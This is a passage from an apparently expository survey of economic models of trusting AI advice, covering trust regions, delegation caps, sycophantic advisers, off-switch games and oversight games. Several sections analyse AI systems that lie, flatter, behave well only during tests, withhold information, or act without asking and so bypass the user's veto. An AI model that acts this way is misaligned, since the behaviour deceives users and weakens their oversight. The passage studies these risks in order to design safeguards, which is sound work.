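In the models so far, the clinician knows how the adviser's aims differ from hers. In practice, an AI system's training may have worked as intended, or it may have given the system aims that nobody has noticed. Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out in *Robust Trust* how a decision-maker should use advice under this kind of doubt.

### An adviser that is either truthful or hostile

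In their model, the adviser is aligned with probability α, the alignment probability, and then reports its estimate truthfully. Otherwise it is misaligned and can send any message. The decision-maker knows α, but not which adviser she has or what a misaligned one would be after. She therefore prepares for the worst and values each rule σ for using advice at

$$U(\sigma)=\alpha\,[\text{payoff if reports are true}]+(1-\alpha)\,[\text{lowest payoff that false reports could cause}].$$

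She picks the rule with the highest value. She may take any action after hearing the report, so this is free choice after advice.

Suppose the hospital now wants to know whether a patient has an infection at all, and half of patients do. The adviser's estimate of the chance of infection is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The clinician again sets a treatment between 0 and 1. The ideal is 1 for an infected patient and 0 for anyone else, and her loss is the squared difference between the treatment and the ideal. If she knew the adviser's true estimate, she would set the treatment equal to it. If she instead ignored the adviser and treated everyone at 0.50, her average loss would be 0.0833 higher.

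If the user takes every report at face value, a misaligned adviser does the most damage by reporting 1.00 whenever its real estimate is below 0.50 and 0.00 whenever it is above. At α = 0.9, her extra loss is 0.0583, so she still gains from listening. At α = 0.8, it is 0.1167, and she would do better to switch the system off.

She can do better than either by limiting how far a report may move her. At α = 0.9, the best rule is to believe any report between 0.24 and 0.76, and to treat anything higher as 0.76 and anything lower as 0.24. Dworczak and Smolin use the term "trust region" for the range of reports she takes at face value. The table gives her extra loss under each rule, calculated from their formulas for this example.

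| Alignment probability | Trust region | Ignore the adviser | Take reports at face value | Use the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0833 | 0.2333 | 0.0808 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.0833 | 0.1167 | 0.0586 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.0833 | 0.0583 | 0.0364 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.0833 | 0.0292 | 0.0210 |

The limits come from Bayes' rule. At α = 0.9, about 21 per cent of the reports the clinician receives are true reports above 0.76, and the patients in these reports have an average infection risk of 0.88. A misaligned adviser sends a high report whenever its real estimate is below 0.50. These false reports make up another 5 per cent of the total, and their patients have an average risk of only 0.25. The average risk across both groups is 0.76, so that is the right treatment level for a high report.

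Moderate reports are safe because a hostile adviser that wants to push the treatment up would report 0.97, which moves the clinician further than 0.60 does. A report of 0.60 therefore comes only from an aligned adviser. If the clinician widened the region to 0.90, she would respond a little better to honest extreme reports, but every false report would move her to 0.90 instead of 0.76.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule in their model is equivalent to a trust region of this kind, for any number of states and actions. When a report falls outside the region, the decision-maker acts on the trusted belief that would reduce her payoff least if the report were true. This loss is called the Bregman distance. When there are only two possible states, the region is an interval around her prior belief. With more states it can have a complicated shape, and they leave how to compute it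 efficiently to later work.

The region also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the clinician considers a missed infection much worse than a needless treatment, the region shifts towards high reports. She already leans towards treating, so a high report changes little, but a false low report could persuade her to withhold treatment from someone who needs it.

The clinician does not have to commit to the rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that finite versions of the model always have a worst-case pattern of lying against which the trust region is the best way to read each report. In the example, more extreme reports are more often false under that pattern. About a third of the reports of 1.00 are false, compared with 7 per cent of the reports of 0.80, and a clinician who allows for this treats both as 0.76. This is nearly the opposite of the cheap-talk equilibrium with a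 known bias, where every report is vague. Here reports in the middle of the scale are exact, and she learns nothing from differences between extreme reports.

Dworczak and Smolin suggest using the rule in radiology, where a model might report the probability that a lesion is malignant. The radiologist would use intermediate probabilities as reported, but would require follow-up tests or a second reading before acting on a near-certain report. How tight the limits should be depends on how much information the model has. If the hospital's adviser could always determine whether a patient was infected, the upper limit at α = 0.9 would be 0.90 instead of 0.76, because honest extreme reports would be far more common.

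### Why one half is enough

In the table, the clinician gains something even at α = 0.6. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the adviser is always worth consulting when the alignment probability is above one half, provided that any new information would improve her decision at least slightly.

The reason is easiest to see when the adviser knows for certain whether the patient is infected. A misaligned adviser can at worst reverse every report, which leaves the report right with probability α. If α is one half, the reports are no better than coin tosses. If α is lower, the misaligned adviser can mix lies with true reports to the same effect. If α is above one half, the reports remain informative even if the misaligned adviser always lies, because they are still right more often than wrong.

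With more than two possible states, less trust can be enough for advice to be informative. Suppose the patient has one of four equally likely infections, the adviser knows which, and α is only 0.3. The misaligned adviser hides the most by naming each of the three wrong infections equally often. The infection named is then the right one 30 per cent of the time, and each of the others 23 per cent, so the clinician learns a little. The misaligned adviser could turn the report into pure noise only if α were 0.25 or lower. In general, the minimum α for informative advice lies between one divided by the number of states and one half, depending on what the adviser knows.

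### When she can only accept or refuse

A veto over a single proposal does not meet the condition that any new information would improve the decision. Suppose accepting a project is worth +1 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, and refusing is worth 0. The project is good with prior probability *p*, the adviser knows whether it is good, and the decision-maker has no evidence of her own.

If she always follows the advice, an aligned adviser earns her *p* on average, because she accepts every good project and no bad one. A misaligned adviser makes her accept every bad project and refuse every good one, which earns her −(1 − p). Her expected payoff is

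$$\alpha p-(1-\alpha)(1-p)=\alpha+p-1.$$

If the user ignores the advice, she accepts every project when *p* is above one half and refuses every project when it is below, so she gets the larger of 2*p* − 1 and 0. Following the advice is better only if α is greater than both *p* and 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.7, α must therefore exceed 0.7. If α is 0.6, following the advice earns 0.3, while accepting every project earns 0.4. The adviser is then no use to her, even though it is more likely than not to be truthful, because a project it calls bad still has a 61 per cent chance of being good and she should accept it anyway.

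Dworczak and Smolin's general result for two actions gives the same answer. Let *G* be the average gain from accepting, counting only the cases where the adviser's information favours accepting, and *L* the average loss, counting only the cases where it favours refusing. The threshold is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\max\{L,G\}}{L+G}.$$

Here *G* = *p* and *L* = 1 − *p*, so the threshold is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. They also show that under the best rule, she trusts every report once the threshold is passed and none below it.

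The threshold rises as the decision-maker becomes surer of what she would do without advice. Suppose a coding agent's commands are harmless 99 per cent of the time, a harmless command saves the user 1 unit of effort, and a harmful one loses her 10. The expected gain from harmless commands, *G*, is then 0.99 and the expected loss from harmful ones, *L*, is 0.10, so she should approve everything unless she is more than 91 per cent sure that the warnings are truthful. If a harmful command lost her 99 units, the threshold would drop to one half. A warning from a half-trusted system therefore helps people who are close to undecided but does almost nothing for those who would have approved anyway.

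A veto is also a handicap when proposals lie on a scale. In the infection example with α = 0.8, suppose the clinician can only accept the proposed treatment or fall back on a default of 0.50, so she can no longer treat a proposal of 0.95 as 0.67. She loses 0.1167 if she accepts everything and 0.0833 if she refuses everything. Accepting only proposals within some fixed distance of the default is always worse than refusing them all. With free choice she would lose only 0.0586. A veto did better than free choice in the previous section because the adviser's bias was small and she knew it, but it does worse here because she is unsure of the adviser's aims.

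### Limiting what the AI can do across many cases

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) also starts from doubt about the AI's aims, but it studies a designer who delegates treatment decisions to the AI and limits its discretion beforehand. The designer can fix the share of each patient group that the AI may treat and restrict the inputs it receives.

A cap on the treatment rate can make it worthwhile to delegate to an AI that is less likely to be aligned. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need a treatment, which is worth +1 for them and −1 for everyone else. With no cap, an aligned AI treats the right 30 per cent, for an average value of 0.3 per patient, while a misaligned one treats the other 70 per cent, for an average of −0.7. Delegation is worthwhile only if α, the probability that the AI is aligned, is above 0.7, as in the accept-or-refuse case. If treatment is capped at 30 per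 cent of patients, the aligned AI still achieves 0.3, but the misaligned one can do no worse than −0.3, so delegation is worthwhile once α exceeds one half. A cap of 10 per cent would reduce the possible gain and loss to 0.1 each. The April 2026 draft shows that when the designer puts no limits on how informative the inputs can be, any improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by an equal amount.

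In the June draft, Fudenberg and Liang add that as the designer accepts more risk, the AI's authority should extend first to the people whose outcomes are most uncertain and then to those whose outcomes are more predictable. Restrictions on the AI's inputs should also be lopsided. For example, the AI may have inputs that are informative about who would benefit from treatment, but only weaker ones about who would be harmed. That seems sensible, since a misaligned system could use precise information about harm to target the people whom treatment would hurt.

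Dworczak and Smolin note that the two models make different assumptions. Fudenberg and Liang's designer can impose the correct overall frequency of treatment but does not know how the inputs relate to the right decision. Dworczak and Smolin's decision-maker knows how well informed the adviser is but cannot check any single report. A hospital, for example, can know that about 30 per cent of its patients need the treatment and cap the treatment rate at that level, but a clinician treating a single patient cannot use such a cap.

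### An adviser that wants to please

An AI system with no hostile aim may still give poor advice because it cares about how the user receives it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposes a framework for this, in which the AI is a consultant with its own information and preferences. It exchanges messages with the user, who keeps the power to take or veto every action that matters. The AI's payoff depends on the state of the world and on the conversation, but not on what the user then does or how it turns out.

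In one example, the AI never says anything false, but its advice is still worth nothing to the user. She chooses between product A, which always gives her 0, and product B, which has two features that are each equally likely to be 1 or 0. B is worth 2 to her if both features are 1, and −1 otherwise. The AI knows the features and may reveal one of them. Its payoff is how much the revealed feature seems to improve her choice, judged before anyone knows the outcome.

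Revealing a 0 earns the AI nothing, because she would have bought A anyway. Revealing a 1 makes B look worth 0.5, so the AI reveals a 1 whenever there is one. A rational user knows this, so a revealed 1 tells her only that the features are not both 0. That leaves a one in three chance that both are 1, and B is worth exactly 0 to her on average. An AI that cared about her outcome would reveal a 0 whenever there was one. She would then buy B only when both features were 1, and would gain 0.5 on average. Both AIs are honest and send messages of the same length, but they differ in which true fact they reveal.

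*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that can distort facts as well as choose which ones to report. The AI has better information than the user about a fact that matters to her, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels. It therefore slants its advice towards what she would like to believe. Sophisticated users expect the slant and correct for the predictable part, but they still learn less because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts.

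A user who knows the tilt still cannot undo that loss. Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the wording of each message adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the message moves one for one with the state, the user's best linear estimate has an average squared error of about 0.009. If the AI instead puts half the weight on the state and half on what she hopes to hear, she can subtract her own hopes exactly, but the message now moves only half as much with the state while the random error stays the same. Her average squared error triples to about 0.027. The constant exaggerator from the first section did not cause this loss, because its reports still moved one for one with the state.

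Users who underestimate the AI's wish to please do worse. They mistake political accommodation for information, so their preferences shape their factual beliefs and they become more polarised. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who need advice least get the best of it. Greater sophistication can help a user interpret the messages but also make the messages worse. The tilt matters most for people whose political preferences and prior beliefs point in different directions, contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber. The model also suggests a way to test a real system. By varying the user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately, a researcher can work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even if the researcher can't change the facts.

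A system can also mislead by choosing which examples to show. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a rational user who asks for data to test a hypothesis and receives examples drawn from the hypothesis instead of from the world. Even if every example is genuine, she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth, because she never sees the examples that might have surprised her.

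Pleasing advice can still be better than no advice. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a moderately sycophantic AI made people's choices less polarised and their answers on objective tasks more accurate. The paper's explanation is that the AI raised considerations people had neglected, which on average pulled them back from their first inclination, and that they may have discounted the flattery. Only 6 of 249 experts had predicted both that sycophancy would push towards polarisation and that the AI would still reduce it. The tilt in Egorov and Sonin's model may well be real but have less effect than the information that comes with it.

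### Worst cases, known probabilities and single encounters

Assuming the worst about a misaligned adviser is too pessimistic when its aims are close to the user's. In the first section, the adviser with a bias of 0.05 removed about four-fifths of the clinician's loss, even though it was never truthful in Dworczak and Smolin's sense. But an adviser can be useless without being hostile. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an adviser that wants the user to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible and commits in advance to how its messages will depend on the facts.

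An adviser is asked a single question whose answer is "yes" 40 per cent of the time. The adviser says "yes" in all of those cases and in an equal number of the others, and says "no" in the remaining 20 per cent. A user who hears "yes" faces even odds and may as well follow the advice. She is right in 60 per cent of cases, the same as if she had ignored the adviser and always answered "no". Yachbes and Tardos show that she also gains nothing when there are several questions whose answers are independent of each other. When the answers are related, she can gain, but never more than half of what she would score without advice. The largest gain in their examples is about a quarter.

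Another objection is that real systems aim for the user's approval, rather than to help or harm her. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models two AI tools that compete for the user's approval, as chatbots do when developers train them on comparisons between answers. In that model, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium in some economic settings but not in others. A trust region would protect the user there too, but she would probably discard good information to guard against lies that such tools have no incentive to tell.

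The assumption that the user knows α is harder to defend. Developers don't publish such a number, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure it. The trust region tolerates some error. Suppose the clinician believes that α is 0.9 and limits reports to between 0.24 and 0.76. She still does better than if she ignored the adviser, as long as the true α is above about 0.73. If she took reports at face value, the true α would have to be above 0.86. But if the true α is 0.6, her limits leave her with a loss of 0.118, compared with 0.083 from ignoring the adviser.

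Testing is the natural way to estimate α, but a misaligned system that can recognise a test may behave well during it. Dworczak and Smolin cite work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen in which the decision-maker simulates tasks so that the AI cannot tell whether a task is real.

Using a single α for every case may also be a mistake. A system could be reliable about antibiotics and heavily biased about referrals to a clinic that its developer owns. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment, whereas trusting it with one particular kind can be worthwhile even if its values are noticeably misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin's model does not cover an adviser that is sincere but overconfident. Their aligned adviser reports correct probabilities, so a clinician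 who worries about miscalibration needs to correct the reports before she applies the limits.

The clinician in *Robust Trust* consults the adviser only once. If she consulted it repeatedly and learned which patients were infected, she could revise α, and a misaligned adviser would have a reason to tell the truth for a while to build a reputation. The one-shot rule is a better guide when she never learns the outcome, or when one false report could do more harm than many true ones do good.

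## Theory of an AI that can act, ask first or be switched off

The adviser in the previous sections always had to put its proposal to someone, but a coding agent with access to a user's machine often does not. It can run a command immediately, drop it, or ask the user first, and she can refuse only if it asks. So we should ask why an AI would submit to a veto before asking how good its advice is under one.

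In the simplest models of this choice, the AI's only goal is to get the user what she wants, so unlike the biased adviser, it has no motive to exaggerate. It may still bypass her, because she makes mistakes or because it cannot tell her everything it knows.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one action and two moves. The action has a value *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off. If either of them switches the AI off, the result is the default, in which nothing happens and the value is 0.

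Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to upgrade a software library. The upgrade is worth +10 to the user if she wants the new features and −8 if she prefers a stable version. The agent puts the probability that she wants the new features at 0.6. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it waits for her decision and she never errs, she approves the upgrade when it is worth +10 and blocks it otherwise, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference, 3.2, is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

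For a human who always decides correctly, the gain from waiting over the AI's next best option is

$$\Delta=\min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off (6 here), and the second is the gain from waiting instead of acting (3.2). Neither can be negative, so the AI never loses by waiting for such a human, and it gains whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible.

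Waiting is worthwhile because the user's decision carries information about *U* that the agent lacks. Uncertainty alone is not enough. An agent that could learn nothing more about *U* might as well replace its distribution with the average, 2.8, and act. If the off switch disabled the agent half the time regardless of what the user wanted, waiting would be worth only 1.4.

Her decision carries less information if she makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever way the truth lies, waiting is worth

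$$0.6\times10\,(1-e)-0.4\times8\,e = 6-9.2e.$$

This falls to 2.8 when *e* is about 0.35. At higher values of *e*, an agent that aims only to benefit her does better by upgrading the library without asking.

Blocking good actions and approving bad ones do not affect the AI's choice equally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the AI any belief about *U* and the human any pattern of error. It shows that the AI's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. In the upgrade example, if the user blocks a fraction *x* of good upgrades and approves a fraction *y* of bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 6(1 − x) − 3.2y. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 2.8, the same as acting, so the agent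 neither gains nor loses by asking her. If she never approves a bad upgrade but blocks 55 per cent of the good ones, waiting is worth only 2.7, so the agent does better by bypassing her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. She approves the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, she would block the good upgrade 12 per cent of the time and approve the bad one 17 per cent of the time, so waiting would be worth about 4.7.

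How much error the agent should tolerate depends heavily on how sure it already is. The table repeats the calculation for different beliefs, with the same error rate for good and bad upgrades.

| Chance that she wants the upgrade | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
| 0.60 | 2.80 | 6.00 | 35% |
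| 0.90 | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain what the human wants has a reason to wait for her decision only if she never errs. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

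### The same aims but different information

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows, and more. This does not hold for a user asked to approve a command she has not read. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see something the other cannot. Both sides still receive the same payoff, and the human is perfectly rational.

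In their File Deletion Game, an assistant has some code that would delete files for the user. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
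| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. On version 1.0 she expects −1 from approving, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects +2, so she approves. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that a question means modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can achieve without talking. The assistant bypasses her on legacy code even though she would never misjudge what she can see. Part of the benefit comes from its choice of whether to ask, which works as a one-bit message.

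If the assistant could name the type of code, it could ask every time. She would approve legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0 and refuse the rest, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can tell the human everything it observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always asks. If the human can tell the AI everything she observes, there is one in which it never needs to ask. Even without messages, the first result holds when the AI's observations add nothing to the human's, and the second holds when hers add nothing to the AI's.

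Garber and colleagues show that better communication or a better-informed human doesn't always make the assistant ask more often. In one variant of the game, the user's system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit, the assistant does best to ask every time. If she can see the full number, it does best to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. In another example, an assistant that can't tell whether a codebase has "some" or "many" bugs fixes them without asking in both cases, while one that can tell the difference asks when there are "some".

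They also prove that a larger but still limited channel from the AI to the human can reduce deference. The example in their appendix does not quite establish this, because always asking does exactly as well as the policy they call optimal, but a small change to the payoffs removes the tie. Suppose an agent has one of three scripts, the user has one of four machines, each side knows only its own part, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. Running the script is worth:

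| User's machine | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

With no messages, the agent should always ask. The user approves only on machine 4, and the average payoff is 5.00. Running script Z without asking would reduce it to 4.92.

Now the agent can send one message with two possible values. Its best policy is to use the message to tell X from Y, where confusion does a lot of harm, and to run Z without asking. This gives an average of 6.58. If it also asked about Z, Z would have to share a message with X or Y. A user who heard "Y or Z" would approve on machine 2 and refuse on machine 3, and both choices are wrong for Z. The average would be 6.50. So adding the message helps the user but takes away one in three of her decisions. With a third value for the message, the agent can name the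 script, and its best policy is again to ask every time, for an average of 6.92.

If both sides play optimally, a larger communication channel never lowers the payoff. In the paper's construction, though, adding one possible message can take the AI from asking every time to asking arbitrarily rarely. A designer who measures human control by counting confirmation requests could therefore judge a better tool less safe, or a worse one safer.

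A wider channel completely solves the file-deletion assistant's problem, because the assistant has no incentive to exaggerate and only lacks a way to communicate the relevant fact. A wider channel would not have helped in the cheap-talk problem from the first section, because the biased adviser would have used it to exaggerate.

Even an AI that shares the user's aims may withhold information from her. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. Suppose she is in one of three situations and the script is of type A or B, all equally likely, and only the AI knows the type. In the first situation, either script gains 1. In the second, A gains 2 and B loses 3. In the third, either loses 4. If she knows her situation, she approves only in the first, since the second is worth −0.5 on average, and the average payoff is 1/3. If she knows only whether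 she is in the third situation, she approves in the other two. The AI then asks about A and drops B, which raises the average payoff to 1/2.

An AI that wants only her good would thus prefer her to know less, because her extra knowledge makes her refuse something the AI has already checked. This incentive disappears if she takes into account that the AI asks only about A. The example matters for honesty because bias is the usual explanation for an adviser that holds back information, and this AI has none. The example doesn't show how often real cases look like this, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are natural.

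### When asking costs something

The off-switch game assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the game ends after one decision. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) drops both assumptions. An already trained agent, which is not retrained, proposes an action at each step. A control layer chooses whether to "play" (carry out the proposal) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can do more than veto, by replacing the action or shutting the system down, but only if the AI asks and she oversees. If the AI plays, she cannot intervene. Overman and Bayati exclude forced intervention to isolate the AI's incentive to defer.

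The paper's first theorem is that if the AI gains by switching from "ask" to "play" in some state, the switch cannot make the human worse off. The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that when either player alone changes its behavior, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a single function shared by both players. Second, the part of the human's payoff outside that function must not fall when the AI stops asking, which rules out cases where the human benefits from being consulted in itself.

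The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward. As Overman and Bayati acknowledge, the guarantee then follows immediately, because whatever raises one player's payoff raises the other's. They also allow each player's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, and show that the human then loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99 this bound is 400κ, so the guarantee is weak over long tasks unless the rewards match almost exactly.

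The second theorem uses a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. If the two players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, then some safe pair of strategies uses the least oversight, and neither player can improve on it alone without risking an unsafe action. A third result shows that if each correction reduces performance by at most ε compared with the original agent's plan, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). All of these results take the designer's list of unsafe actions as given.

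Players may fail to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Overman and Bayati's simulation uses penalties of 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. With these penalties, on a single unsafe step, the players lose 0.2 if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI acts without asking and the human trusts it, they lose 50, but neither can reduce the loss alone, because asking a human who trusts, or overseeing an AI that never asks, only adds 0.1. This is the shared-aims counterpart of the babbling equilibrium in cheap talk.

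In the simulation, training reached the good equilibrium. The original agent had learned a route across a grid before Overman and Bayati added lava to the grid, and the human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models on 144 tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user has not clearly said which guests. One model played the AI and the other played the human, so the test was of whether two models can learn to coordinate, and a person might not learn to do the same.

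Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the play-or-ask interface and the shared reward but gives each side private information. The AI knows how good its proposal is, and the human knows how much she cares about each outcome. To make the problem solvable, Tong assumes that the action in one round does not change the situation in the next (the "contextual bandit" of the title).

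In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The grab is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has partly collapsed. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator can't see it from the floor. She puts the chance of damage at 0.30, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve. She would step in only if she put the chance above 0.34.

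Suppose the human treats the robot's question as routine and goes by her own estimate. The robot has found a broken bracket, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and she would approve anyway, so it goes ahead without asking and the shelf comes down. The robot foresaw this outcome, and both sides wanted to avoid it.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she can infer from a question that the bracket is broken, and she stops the grab if she minds such accidents enough. The robot thinks there is an even chance that she does. Asking is worthwhile as long as that chance is above 100/840, or about 0.12, and at an even chance it gains an average of 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per grab. Tong proves that this threshold does not depend on how common hazards are when there are two types on each side, beliefs are independent and the human can only allow or stop the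 action. The frequency of hazards affects only how much the team gains.

If a robot asked before every grab, its questions would leave her estimate at 0.30, and she would approve each time. This suggests that when a tool asks for confirmation of everything, users learn nothing from a request about the risk of a particular action and are left with their own guess. Tong recommends making requests credible, or making them scarce and therefore informative.

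Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn in two ways that the proposals are hazardous. The first is by seeing an accident. In the example, 90 per cent of hazardous grabs end in an accident that a sound shelf never produces, so one accident is enough. The second is for the robot to start asking while she still approves everything, so that she treats its question as a warning from the next round on. Tong shows that asking early is better than never asking if the chance that she minds is above 0.12/γ, which is slightly higher than 0.12 because the loss comes before the benefit. How asking early compares with learning from accidents remains unresolved, as does the best policy over many rounds.

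### Objections to an uncertain AI

The case for deference in the off-switch game depends on an AI that is unsure what the human wants, and critics have challenged that assumption in several ways. One practical complaint is that asking takes up the human's time. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the game's main results hold only if giving feedback is no burden. In the upgrade example, an agent that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.08 by waiting for a user who never errs, so any penalty above 0.08 for taking up her time would lead it to act without waiting. That can be the right decision for her if the agent's confidence is justified.

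Wängberg and colleagues note that an AI can also be too uncertain, which gives it a strong incentive to wait but makes it too inefficient to be useful. They add that an AI devoted to the human's payoff will take decisions away from her if it considers her too irrational to judge what is good for her. They therefore treat the game as one in which the two sides may conflict, even though the AI is working for her.

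Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about what the human wants gives an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone and let her decide. Designers could instead try to make the AI indifferent to being switched off, but they argue that earlier work of this kind could at best make an AI indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

The hardest objection is that the AI may stop being uncertain about the human's preferences. An essay on Arbital, a website of explanations about AI alignment, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. As the AI learns what the human wants, it moves down the table for the upgrade example and the human error rate it tolerates shrinks towards zero, so it has the least reason to obey when it is most capable.

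Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a partial reply. Even an AI that knows exactly what the human wants may lack a fact about the world that she has, and it should then let her stop it. This reply doesn't apply when the AI's observations already include everything she could contribute, because Garber and colleagues' results show that such an AI never needs to ask.

An AI that knows both the facts and what the human wants arguably does her no harm by acting. Garber and colleagues are wary of this argument because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about, so she might reject a policy that maximises it.

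The AI may also be overconfident. Suppose the coding agent is 99 per cent sure that the user wants the upgrade when the evidence supports only 60 per cent, and that she errs 5 per cent of the time. The agent would wait for her decision only if she erred less than 0.8 per cent of the time, so it upgrades without asking and earns 2.8 on average, where waiting would have earned 5.5. The theorem about waiting takes the AI's belief as given, whether or not it is justified, so an overconfident agent can skip a check that would have corrected it.

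## Simulations and training studies of advisers rewarded for acceptance

Developers train AI advisers on rewards, and an adviser keeps the ways of reporting that earned the most reward. An equilibrium is a reasonable guess about where training ends, but the theory doesn't establish whether training reaches one or, if there are several, which one. To find out, economists have had simple learning programs play the cheap-talk game, and computer scientists have trained language models on the approval of real or simulated people.

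### A learning adviser with an ideal reader

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replace the rational adviser of the Crawford–Sobel model with a Q-learner, a program that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. Their main simulations have 21 evenly spaced states and 21 messages, so the program keeps 441 estimates. In the hospital example, the adviser sees a patient at 0.20, sends a message, observes the treatment, and moves its estimate for that message in that state a twentieth of the way towards the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random.

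The clinician in this model interprets the adviser's messages ideally, because she always knows its current strategy, including how often it experiments. For each message, she prescribes the treatment that matches the average state in which the adviser sends it. She is free to choose any treatment after receiving the advice.

When the adviser and the clinician share the same aims, the adviser learns to inform her even if its messages mean nothing at first. Suppose she starts by treating everyone at 0.50, and the adviser happens to send one message slightly more often for patients at 0.20. She then treats slightly below 0.50 when she receives that message, which suits those patients better. The adviser's estimate of the reward for sending them that message rises, so it sends the message for them more often. Babbling, which the equilibrium theory can't rule out, therefore doesn't last. But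 this requires the clinician to notice a tiny change in what a message means, and she won't if she has stopped reading the alerts.

Calvano and colleagues prove that, in any habit the unbiased adviser settles on, states that share a message are neighbours, the middle state has its own message, and neighbouring groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the vaguest habit that fits these rules uses nine messages. The adviser reports each of the three states around 0.50 exactly, and the groups grow towards the ends of the scale, where the four mildest states share one message and the four most severe share another.

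Even this habit gives the clinician 98 per cent of the attainable surplus, which is the gain from having exact reports instead of no advice. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, the share was between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent. The guaranteed share gets closer to 100 per cent as the number of states grows. However, the nine-message habit scores only about 0.68 on the mutual information measure.

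### Why experimenting blurs the reports

None of the runs that started from babbling ended in exact reporting, and neither did any of the 1,000 runs that started from exact reporting, even though exact reporting is best for both sides. This happened because the adviser has to experiment in order to learn.

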